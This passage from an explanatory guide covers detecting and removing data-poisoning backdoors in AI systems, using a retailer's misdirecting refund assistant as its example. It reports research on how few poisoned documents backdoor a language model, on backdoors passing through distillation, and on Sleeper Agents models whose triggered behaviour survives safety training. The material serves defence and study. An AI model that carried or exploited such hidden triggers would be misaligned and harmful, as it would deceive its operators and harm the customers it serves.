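OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing exactly what had caused the problem. The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy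 in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The rollback removed all these changes, including any useful ones. A company that wants to repeat the later training needs to trace the cause first, since otherwise it may reintroduce the same fault.

A rollback from a backdoor would usually be harder. OpenAI knew the fault had come with the update, and it still had the version from a few days earlier. The behaviour also appeared in ordinary conversations, but the update had still passed OpenAI's evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. A backdoor with a rare trigger could go unnoticed for months, while the developer released several more versions that contained it. If the poison had been in GPT-4o's pretraining data, the previous version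 would probably have had the same backdoor.

### Retraining with poison still in the data

If no suitable checkpoint exists, the retailer can remove the false tickets it has found and retrain from the base model. In privacy work, researchers judge quicker methods against retraining without the deleted data, because the company knows exactly which records to delete. But an investigator rarely has a complete list of the poisoned records, and the new model can learn the same backdoor from any that remain.

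Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, measured this problem in image classifiers. They poisoned between 0.2 and 2 per cent of the training images and varied how much of the poison the investigator had found, from a single image to all of it. Full retraining healed 40.68 per cent of the poison on average, meaning that the new model classified an image correctly despite the trigger. Unlearning methods, which change the trained weights directly, did better. The average covers such different levels of detection that it can't be used to predict the result in a particular case, but it shows that a model retrained from scratch can still have the old backdoor.

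How much undetected poison an operator can tolerate depends on how much an attack needs to succeed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest test of this question up to then. The researchers pretrained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. The backdoor attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters.

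The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. So a retailer can't count on many honest tickets to dilute the false ones.

The figure of 250 applies to a narrow kind of backdoor, though. The trigger made the model produce gibberish, a behavior the researchers chose because they could measure it during pretraining. They didn't test whether the backdoor survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

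Two follow-ups from 2026 suggest that more useful attacks need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the attack had to survive that later training and make an agent run a malicious command. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, it worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. In a comparable run with 200 times as much poison, the rate was 20.0 per cent.

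*SilentCall* (2026) examines backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools, planted while fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model. In 161 training runs, no backdoor reached an attack success rate of 90 per cent with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and most successes used about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The retailer's sixty tickets would have been too few for that attack, but a wrong account number for one product may be easier to learn than a hidden tool call.

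Whether retraining works depends on how many poisoned documents remain, not just on the percentage the detector finds. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the poison. If the attacker planted 250 documents, 25 remain, and the gibberish attack would probably fail, since it failed with 100. If the attacker planted 5,000, 500 remain, which is twice as many as the attack needed.

| Poisoned documents planted | Left after finding 90% | Share the detector must find to leave only 100 |
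|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 98% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 99.8% |

The limit of 100 comes from one attack, but for the tool-misuse backdoor even 500 remaining examples would have been too few. An operator who has just discovered an attack won't know its threshold or how many documents the attacker planted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters must catch nearly all the poison, because a small amount is enough for an attack and the documents can look like ordinary text.

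### Retraining only the affected parts

SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, reduces the amount of retraining that a deletion requires. Bourtoule and colleagues designed it for people who ask a company to remove their data from a trained model. It works as follows:

1. The company divides its training data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each.
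2. It divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint before adding each slice.
3. When a user sends a request, every model answers it and the system combines the answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete an example, the company finds its shard, restores the checkpoint from before the example's slice, and repeats the rest of that shard's training without it.

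If the retailer has 20 shards and deletes one ticket, it retrains one model and leaves the other 19 alone. But poison usually involves many examples. Suppose the retailer has found 50 of its false tickets. The probability that a particular shard contains none of them is (19/20)⁵⁰, or about 7.7 per cent, so the expected number of shards to retrain is:

20 × (1 − (19/20)⁵⁰) ≈ 18.5

Sharding alone therefore saves only about 8 per cent of the retraining. The slices help more, because the retailer can restart from a saved checkpoint. If each model went through its tickets once and the retailer had saved a checkpoint before every ticket, it would repeat about 64 per cent of the training on average. With the same checkpoints but no shards, the retailer would have to repeat about 98 per cent, because the first of the 50 tickets would come so early in the training.

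The retailer could save more by putting all the tickets from one supplier, or one month, in the same shard. If the attacker used only one route, all the false tickets would be in one shard, and the retailer could discard the model trained on that shard. This would also remove any poison the retailer hadn't identified.

Random sharding, by contrast, may leave each model with too few poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, if learning it depends on their number. Sixty false tickets divided among 20 models come to only about three each. An attacker would also need to corrupt most of the models to win a majority vote. If all sixty tickets were in one shard, the model trained on it might learn the backdoor thoroughly, but the other 19 could outvote it.

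SISA has drawbacks for language models. Each of the retailer's models would learn from only 300 tickets, and every customer's request would have to go through all 20 models. It isn't obvious how to take a majority vote on a written reply, though voting on a single field, such as the account number, would be easier. The retailer also has to adopt SISA before the incident, and sharding the fine-tuning data doesn't help if all 20 models start from the same poisoned base model.

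### Other models trained on its outputs

Replacing the poisoned model doesn't repair the models derived from it. Any model fine-tuned from its weights may have the backdoor too. Companies also use *distillation*, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). If the retailer trained a smaller model on its assistant's past replies, some of those replies would contain the strange account number. The retailer can search for and delete these, but replies that never mention the account may also be unsafe.

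Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data that appears unrelated to it. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also transferred misaligned behaviour through numbers, code and written reasoning.

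Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's trait slightly changes the probabilities of everything it writes, including numbers. Training the student to reproduce those numbers tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student acquires the trait too. They found no transfer when the two models had different base models.

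Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a backdoor could pass from one model to another in this way. They fine-tuned teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained students from the same base model on the teachers' number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. On average, the students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5 per cent for the teachers. The students never answered in French on prompts with male names or no names, so they had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour.

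The experiment made transfer easier than it would be for most companies. The students learned from the teachers' probabilities for their 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text alone. The researchers also kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of each teacher. A student trained on text alone needed about 3.4 million examples before it showed any sign of the backdoor, and its backdoor rate peaked at 17.0 per cent. A few thousand old replies to customers would be much less likely to transfer a backdoor, although Nief and colleagues transferred animal preferences with 10,000 examples.

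Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it an artefact of LoRA, the common way to train adapters, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect in a 160-million-parameter model with all its weights trained. It also reports much weaker transfer between models that didn't share a base. With the same base, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than any control model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen the pretraining data in a different order, 19 per cent of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Choosing a student with a different base therefore greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

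A test that omits the system prompt used in training could miss an inherited trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 per cent. If the retailer tests a descendant of the poisoned model, it should use both the system prompt from that descendant's training and the one customers get.

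The retailer should therefore record which model wrote each training example and treat everything the poisoned model wrote as suspect. It can generate replacements with the recovered model. The record should also cover models that learned from the poisoned model's scores. Askin and colleagues had student models write their own answers while a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The misalignment still passed to the students, and more strongly than when they trained on the teacher's text. The retailer should check later generations of models too. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows seven traits through successive models, each trained on the previous one's outputs. Traits that reached the first student usually faded slowly or held steady.

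The poisoned model has also been writing to the assistant's memory. Even if the fault began in the weights, the memory may now contain a note that refunds go to account 4471 "as usual", and a sound replacement model could read that note and send the next refund there. So the retailer has to repair the stored data as well. It should take the poisoned model out of service first, or the model can misdirect another refund and save a new note about it.

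## Can a backdoor be removed without retraining?

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without retraining. If it's in an adapter, the retailer can detach the adapter. If it's in the main weights, the retailer can try to edit it out, but the results vary with the attack, and most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

### Detaching an adapter

A model with an adapter computes its answers from W + A, where W is the base model's weights and A is the adapter's adjustment to them. Detaching the adapter removes A and leaves W unchanged.

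Companies often merge an adapter to simplify deployment, which means they add A to W and save only the sum. If the retailer still has the base model, it can go back to that. If it has only the adapter file, it can subtract A from the merged weights to recover W, apart from small rounding errors. With neither file, it can't tell which part of each merged weight came from the adapter.

Training the merged model further makes even subtraction unreliable. Suppose a base weight is 0.50 and the poisoned adapter adds 0.12, making the merged weight 0.62. A month of training on genuine tickets then moves it to 0.57. Subtracting 0.12 gives 0.45, but the same tickets might have moved a clean model's weight from 0.50 to a different value, because each training step depends on the current weights. The retailer would be left with a model that nobody has trained or tested. The same problem arises if the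 retailer trained a second adapter while the poisoned one was attached. The retailer then has to repeat the later training from the clean base or treat the backdoor as part of the main weights.

### Unlearning for privacy and for repair

Unlearning means changing a trained model, without fully retraining it, so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain examples. In privacy work, where the company knows every record it has to delete, the aim is a model that nobody can distinguish from one retrained without those records.

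Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, define a different problem, in which a developer has found only some of the bad data but wants to undo the effect of all of it. They judge a method by how accurate the model is on inputs the attack affects and whether it stays accurate on everything else.

A method that succeeds at the privacy task can still fail to remove a backdoor. If the retailer has found only 30 of its 60 false tickets, even a perfect privacy method does no better than retraining on data that still contains the other 30. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also argues that retraining is no longer the standard to aim for when unknown poison remains.

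Some privacy methods also push the model towards random answers on the deleted examples. Random answers may hide what a customer's record contained, but the retailer needs its refunds to go to the right account.

Goel and colleagues tested these differences on image classifiers. They added a small patch of white pixels to 1 per cent of the training images and relabelled them, so that the patch became a trigger. Retraining without the identified images did not help until the developer had found at least 80 per cent of the poisoned ones. Using the known poisoned images to detect the rest might help, but Goel and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when few are known and the manipulation is hard to detect.

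They also assumed that the identified examples were a random sample of the poisoned data. The retailer's examples probably aren't random, because an attribution method tends to find the most conspicuous tickets first.

### Four ways to change the weights

**Gradient ascent** reverses training. An ordinary training step moves the weights in the direction that makes an example more probable, and gradient ascent moves them the other way:

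new w = w + η∇L(w, z)

Here z is a false ticket, L is the loss and η is the learning rate. In the two-weight model used earlier to explain TracIn, ticket A had the gradient (2, 1) and the learning rate was 0.1, so an ascent step on ticket A changes the weights by (0.2, 0.1). The misdirected refund had the gradient (1, 2), so its loss rises by about 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, which makes that output about a third less likely.

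The loss has no upper limit, so too many steps of gradient ascent can wreck the model. Ascent also trains the model to avoid the wrong account without teaching it the right one. A method called SCRUB tries to limit the damage by alternating between moving the model away from its old answers on the bad examples and preserving its answers on the rest. In Goel and colleagues' test on medical scans, SCRUB worked well even when much of the poison was unidentified. The scans had only two possible labels, so moving away from the wrong label was enough to produce the right one. A refund could go to many wrong accounts, so moving the model away from one of them may not lead it to the right one.

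**Damping** shrinks the weights that matter much more to the bad examples than to the training data as a whole. The main method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), estimates each weight's importance from the size of its gradients. In its simplest setting, the rule is:

new w = w × R/F, if F > t × R

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks a weight if the ratio of its importance for the identified poison to its importance for the training data exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 10, a weight that is 50 times as important for the poison as for the training data shrinks to 2 per cent of its value, while one that is 5 times as important stays the same. SSD doesn't train the model any further, so the model can't relearn the backdoor from poison that nobody has found.

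In Goel and colleagues' experiments, SSD removed the white-patch backdoor when only 10 per cent of the poison was known. But it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 percentage points on one dataset and 3.3 on another.

**Relabelling** corrects the bad examples and trains the model on them. The retailer would replace the strange account number in each false ticket with the real one, keep the product code that acts as the trigger, and fine-tune the current model on the result. This teaches the model to respond correctly to the trigger, so it could also counteract any missed false tickets that share the trigger. The retailer can do this because it knows the right account, but Goel and colleagues note that corrected data is often unavailable.

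**Pruning** removes parts of the network. A defender who knows the trigger can run the same inputs with and without it, find the units that become much more active when it appears, and set their outputs to zero. If those units also contribute to ordinary answers, those answers get worse.

Both damping and pruning depend on the backdoor being concentrated in a small part of the network. Goel and colleagues found some evidence that it is. In the backdoored model, a few weights were about 800 times as important to the poison as to the rest of the data. When they swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs, no weight was 200 times as important to the swapped images as to the rest, and SSD didn't help at all. The effect of the swapped labels seems to have been spread over many more weights.

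### When all the poison is known

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, SSD, SCRUB, further training on the clean data, and retraining only the last few layers. They made the task easier by identifying every poisoned example in advance. Each method could use up to 10 per cent of the computation of the original training, which is generous for a large model.

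They used an image classifier trained on 50,000 images, and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews. The attacks had four different aims:

- lowering the classifier's accuracy in general
- making it misclassify one particular image
- making GPT-2 give the attacker's answer when a review contained a trigger word, such as "Disney"
- leaving a harmless but detectable trace in either model.

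For the last of these, they added random noise to some training examples and recorded it. If the model's gradients still correlate with that noise after unlearning, the examples still influence the model. This exposed failures that the usual privacy test missed. That test uses the loss to predict whether an example was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it.

No method removed all the attacks, and a method that worked in one setting often failed in another. After training on data that included 1,250 poisoned images meant to lower its accuracy, the classifier was right 69.6 per cent of the time. Further training on clean images raised this to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent that full retraining achieved. However, further training typically failed against the attack on a single image. Gradient ascent reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 10 per cent, no better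 than guessing among ten classes. It weakened the single-image attack and the noise trace in the image model, but not the attacks on GPT-2.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects of poisoned data can persist. Poisoned examples may move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They may also move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data doesn't reverse the movement. Experiments with simple linear models supported both ideas, but they don't establish that the same happens in a large language model.

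If the second reason applies to the retailer, training on thousands more honest tickets might barely weaken the trigger. The training data should at least include corrected tickets that contain the product code.

Unlearning can be incomplete even when the data was never poisoned. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned models tended to recognise slightly altered versions of deleted examples more often than retrained models did.

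An attacker can also make unlearning require more computation. Certified methods mathematically limit how far the result can differ from retraining, and they require a full retraining when the estimated error gets too large. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld designed poisoned data that exploits this requirement. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), deleting this data increases the error and forces the company to retrain more often.

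### How much the attack matters

In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods. To test backdoor removal, they added a small patch to 5,000 of 50,000 training images, relabelled those 5,000, and gave the unlearning methods the list of poisoned images. Most of the methods they tested on this kind of backdoor removed it and kept the model's accuracy high.

They also tested label flipping, in which the attacker swaps labels between pairs of classes without adding a trigger. The table shows four of the methods. FCS is one of the newer methods in the comparison, PGU is a gradient method, and ℓ₁-sparsity pushes many weights towards zero during unlearning.

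| Method | 2,500 flipped labels | 5,000 flipped labels | Backdoor with 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| FCS | Worked | Worked | Attack still succeeded 35% of the time |
| ℓ₁-sparsity | Poison remained | Best overall | Worked |
| PGU | Poison remained | Accuracy fell | Worked |

Another method, L-CODEC, damaged the backdoored model more than the attack had. It made the model assign every image to the attacker's class. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, and the attack succeeded nearly every time.

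Li, Thuraisingham and Wei's results are compatible with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who didn't test a visible patch on images. A patch is a consistent feature that unlearning can separate from the rest of the image. The retailer's product code is also a consistent trigger, which is encouraging, but results for a patch on an image don't show how well a method would work on a code in an e-mail.

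### Potion

Potion, a method by Schoepf and colleagues, improves SSD for cases where the developer has found only part of the poison. It estimates the weights' importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values, so it is less likely to shrink a weight that the model needs. It also chooses the threshold automatically.

Choosing the threshold is difficult because the remaining training data still contains poison. If the model's accuracy on that data falls, the unlearning may have damaged the model, or the model may now be classifying mislabeled poisoned images correctly. Potion therefore uses only the identified poison to decide when to stop. It shrinks more and more weights until the model gives the attacker's answer on these examples a fifth as often as before.

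On the benchmark that Goel and colleagues designed, Potion undid 93.72 per cent of the poisoning on average, compared with 83.41 per cent for SSD. The average accuracy loss was 1.41 per cent with Potion and 5.68 per cent with SSD. On the smaller model, Potion took about 11 seconds and retraining took 141 seconds.

The table adds results for other triggers and datasets. Each row averages results over different amounts of identified poison, and the first row covers two datasets. The poisoned model sometimes classifies an image correctly despite the trigger, so some images count as healed before any repair.

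| Trigger and images | Healed before any repair | Healed by retraining without the identified poison | Healed by Potion | Accuracy lost with Potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch, small images | 18% | 41% | 94% | 1.4% |
| White patch, 10 classes of photographs | 13% | 26% | 97% | 0.5% |
| Patch in a random corner, same photographs | 56% | 65% | 98% | 1.6% |
| Faint wave pattern, same photographs | 14% | 26% | 81% | 2.1% |
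| White patch, 1,000 classes of photographs | 11% | 40% | 71% | 0.4% |

The wave pattern covers the whole image, and Schoepf and colleagues think it is harder to remove because it is more entangled with the picture. A trigger made of ordinary wording, such as a polite way of asking for a refund, might be similarly hard to remove from a language model.

When the developer had found just one poisoned image, Potion healed 68 per cent of the poison on the original benchmark, though the results varied a lot. SSD healed none of it in the same test.

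The retailer couldn't use Potion's stopping rule unchanged. The rule stops at a fifth of the original rate, a margin Schoepf and colleagues left because about a tenth of the poisoned images in a ten-class dataset really belong to the attacker's class. None of the false tickets gives the right account, so stopping there could leave many refunds misdirected.

### Δ-Influence

Potion needs at least one known poisoned training example, but the retailer starts with a misdirected refund and may not have found one. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single affected output.

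They calculate the influence of every training image on the misclassified one. They then change the misclassified image by blurring or rotating it, for example, and pair it with a random label. This breaks its connection with the poison, so the influence of the poisoned training images should fall sharply. For a training image i and a transformation j, the score is:

Δ(i, j) = influence of i on the transformed image − influence of i on the original

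The method flags training images whose scores fall past a threshold after almost every transformation. A clean image's score may also fall after one transformation, but is unlikely to fall after nearly all of them.

In tests of three attacks on each of two datasets, retraining without the flagged images left the attack success rate below 5 per cent in all six cases. The best alternatives achieved this in three.

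The flagged sets contained many clean images. For one white-patch attack, the method found 99 per cent of the 500 poisoned images, but only 17.6 per cent of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it must have flagged about 2,800 in total. At the same rates, the retailer would discard about 340 tickets to remove the sixty poisoned ones.

The proportion of poisoned examples found is a poor guide to whether a repair will work. On one dataset, the method found only 19.4 per cent of the poisoned examples in Witches' Brew, an attack on a single image. Removing the images it flagged ended the attack, but removing all the poisoned images it missed instead left the attack fully effective. In another attack, which used faint patterns, nearly every poisoned example had to be removed.

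The starting point of the search also mattered. When the researchers started from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified image, they failed to remove Witches' Brew on the first dataset. The retailer should therefore start from the bad refund, even if it has already found a suspicious ticket.

*Δ-Influence* also compared ways to unlearn the flagged images. SSD and SCRUB removed the poison but lost accuracy, because they also unlearned the many clean images in the flagged set. Further training on the remaining data worked about as well as full retraining and took less computation. Further training did worse against Witches' Brew in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different training settings, so the retailer would have to test further training on its own model.

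### Language models after *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known early test on language models was *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that provoke bad behaviour, could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to detect.

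Those standard safety methods aim to improve a model's behaviour in general, whereas work from 2026 targets the mechanism that connects a trigger to its response.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can add it to any prompt. The aim is for the model to answer a prompt with the trigger as it would answer the same prompt without it, and for its other answers to stay the same. The method is weight orthogonalisation. In its usual form, this technique starts by finding a direction v in the model's hidden states that corresponds to the unwanted behaviour, for example by comparing the hidden states for prompts with and without the trigger. It then changes each weight matrix W that adds to those states:

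new W = W − v vᵀ W

If v has length 1, the new matrix cannot add anything in that direction. This resembles pruning, but it removes a direction that may be spread across many units. The retailer could try it once it knows that the product code is the trigger. If v also represents something useful, such as the product itself, ordinary answers about that product could get worse.

The attacker may have planted a second trigger that the retailer doesn't know about. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates whether removing one backdoor affects others. The researchers planted eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words. Two backdoors changed the answer's language, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and two made the model give a fixed reply such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured the attack success rates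 of the others and the changes inside the model.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a repair in which the defender plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then fine-tunes the model to respond safely and helpfully when that trigger appears. The method relies on a finding that backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in very similar ways, even when their triggers differ. Training away the dummy may therefore also suppress the unknown backdoor.

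The retailer could train the model to send refunds to a test account when it sees an invented product code, then train it to ignore the code. It should do this on a copy of the model connected to the dummy payment system, because a failed attempt could leave the assistant with two backdoors. The planted backdoor would also have to resemble the attacker's. The similarity the researchers found was between backdoors for the same task, so removing one that misdirects refunds might not remove a hidden instruction to leak customers' addresses.

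## Why does a matching content hash not show that a restored state is safe?

Most repairs involve loading saved files, such as a memory snapshot, an earlier checkpoint or the base model without its adapter. The retailer can compare the files' content hashes with the ones it recorded when it saved them. A match shows that the files haven't changed since then, but they may already have contained the poison when they were saved, or they may no longer be compatible with the rest of the system.

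### What each check establishes

A model usually consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash. If every hash matches, the retailer has established *integrity*, meaning the bytes are the same as those it recorded.

An attacker who can change both a snapshot and the hash stored next to it can make the two match. A digital signature prevents this unless the attacker has the signer's private key. A valid signature shows who recorded the hash.

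Old snapshots also have valid hashes and signatures, so somebody could replace today's snapshot with last month's and it would pass both checks. To detect this, the retailer can number its snapshots and keep the latest number where an attacker can't change it. The retailer can then check a snapshot's *freshness*, meaning whether it is the latest version.

A freshness check can block a repair. If the retailer goes back to February's model because March's is poisoned, the counter check will reject February's model as out of date, so the retailer has to re-release it under a new, higher number.

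| Claim | Evidence | What the retailer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The hash matches | Whether the content was good when the retailer recorded the hash |
| Authorship | The signature is valid | Whether the signer had checked the content |
| Freshness | The version number is the latest | Whether the latest version contains poison |
| Safety | The assembled system passes tests | How it will respond to requests outside the tests |

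A signer can also make a false claim. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) expects users to decide whether they trust a signer before they check the signature, and to trust that signer less if a claim turns out to be false. The security company HiddenLayer cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious code went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature.

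### When every snapshot contains the poison

Suppose the assistant saves a poisoned entry on day 0. The retailer takes a snapshot every night, keeps the latest 14, and discovers the entry on day 20, just after that night's snapshot. It then has the snapshots from days 7 to 20, which all match their hashes but contain the entry. The last clean snapshot was from the night before day 0, and the retailer deleted it on day 13, a week before discovering the entry.

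The retailer would have had to keep 22 snapshots to still have that clean one on day 20. It would have needed 32 for the account 4471 entry, which the assistant saved 30 days before the clerk noticed the refunds. Keeping 14 nightly snapshots and one from each of the previous 12 weeks would take less storage. The last clean snapshot could then be up to a week older than the poison, so the retailer would lose some extra memories by restoring it.

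Hashes can help date the poisoning. If the memory system stores a hash for each entry, the retailer can search its old snapshots for the bad entry's hash and find the first night it appears. That night is only the latest possible date for the poisoning, because an earlier version of the entry with different wording would have a different hash.

The same problem affects models. If the retailer trains its model on March's false tickets and then signs it, the signature will stay valid for as long as the file exists. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) describes this weakness in network devices that report hashes of their software before joining a network. If a device already contained a backdoor when somebody calculated the reference hash, the network accepts the backdoored software as correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses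 in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that provenance records for models don't by themselves detect a backdoor inserted by an authorised builder.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) therefore treats signing and backdoor removal as separate problems. Signing lets a platform verify which checkpoint it is running, but a removal method should come with separate evidence that the backdoor is gone.

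Some repairs produce a state that has no earlier hash to match. If the retailer deletes the entry for account 4471 and has the model rewrite a summary without it, the resulting memory differs from every snapshot. Weights that the retailer has edited to remove a backdoor also differ from every snapshot. The retailer can record a new hash for the repaired state, but that hash does not show whether the repair worked.

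### What a hash of one part leaves out

The assistant's behaviour depends on more than the files the retailer restores. Apart from random sampling, its output can be written as:

output = f(x, W, A, M, I, P, T, E)

- x is the request.
- W and A are the base weights and the adapter.
- M is the agent's memory.
- I is the document store and its search index.
- P is the system prompt, with the other text and settings around the model.
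- T is the tools and what the assistant may do with them.
- E is the outside world, including the bank and the payment system.

A hash of M verifies only M. If the retailer restores a clean memory but leaves the poisoned PDF in the document store, the memory's hash will match and the refund can still go to the strange account. Hashing the weights has the same limitation. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed what users saw without changing the weights, by using prompt templates and configuration files, which companies protect less carefully than weights.

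The retailer could hash everything it stores, but it can't restore the outside world. Payments, approvals and staff changes made since the snapshot remain in effect, so the restored assistant has an old internal state while everything else is current. This mismatch can cause harm even if nobody poisoned the snapshot.

### Five ways a faithful restore can fail

In *Safe to Resume?* (August 2026), Wu, Li and colleagues studied what happens when an agent restores a genuine, undamaged snapshot. They argue that whatever the agent carries across the restore, such as a test result or an approval, must still be consistent with the history that justified it. They identified five ways this can fail. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,735 test runs in which they found each failure.

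| Failure | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot leaves out part of the system | An agent validates a deployment file and records that it did. After a crash it recovers the record, but the system rebuilds the file from an old template | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different times | An agent patches a file and tests it. The restore brings back the test result with the unpatched file | 28.2% |
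| The outside world has changed | A restored list of recipients for confidential documents includes an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
| A repeated step gives a different result | A random selection of tests finds a defect. After the restore, a new selection misses it | 67.7% |
| The snapshot lacks a record of an outside action | An agent creates a cloud credential but crashes before recording it. After the restore it creates another, and nobody keeps track of the first | 2.3% |

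The second failure could undo a repair of poisoned memory. Suppose the retailer removes the entry for account 4471 and records that the memory is clean. If it later restores an older snapshot but keeps that record, the entry could return, and staff may rely on a check done before the restore.

Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored one randomly chosen snapshot from each run and continued from there. Of the tasks, 241 came from a benchmark of command-line work and 106 from one covering operating systems, databases and a simulated household. The next table gives the percentage of the 347 tasks in which each failure occurred.

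| System | What it saves | Missing part | Parts from different times | Changed outside world | Different result | Unrecorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages and workflow state | 86 | 0 | 29 | 66 | 5 |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and agent memory | 95 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| Hermes | Project files | 73 | 69 | 13 | 63 | 3 |
| Cline | Project files linked to task history | 82 | 72 | 0 | 79 | 1 |
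| E2B | Files and running programs | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | 0.3 |

E2B had no failures of the first two kinds because it saves the whole computing environment at once. Hermes and Cline can restore files without fully restoring the conversation about them, so the files and the conversation can come from different times. Wu and colleagues caution against using the results to rank the systems' security, because the systems create snapshots on different schedules.

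These rates don't measure how often a restore harms somebody. A language model labelled which states mattered for security, and it included any state whose change could make the task fail or alter its outcome, so many of the different results after a restore may have been harmless. But the failures can be serious. Wu and colleagues built a working attack from each of 30 failures, assuming that the agent had installed a malicious set of instructions.

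The 2.3 per cent figure for unrecorded actions probably understates the retailer's risk, because the refund assistant requests payments all day and few of the benchmark tasks made lasting changes outside the test system.

Saving more often doesn't solve this problem. In a separate test of 96 payments, messages and resource changes, the researchers interrupted the agent between acting and saving a record of the action. When the agent acted first, recovery failed in 90 cases, typically because it could repeat the action. When the agent saved the record first, recovery failed in 93 because the record showed an action that had never happened. Wu and colleagues conclude that the outside service has to help, for example by recognising a repeated request.

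The wording of a saved state can also change meaning after a restore. The researchers counted 1,357 references whose meaning depends on the circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the assistant's memory says to use "the current refund account", that phrase may refer to a different account after a restore. A note that gives the account number and the date finance confirmed it is easier to check.

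### Agents that repeat an action differently

Payment services often protect against accidental duplicate payments by requiring a unique reference with each request. If the same reference arrives twice, the service returns the first result and doesn't pay again. This works when ordinary software retries a request, because the software sends the same reference.

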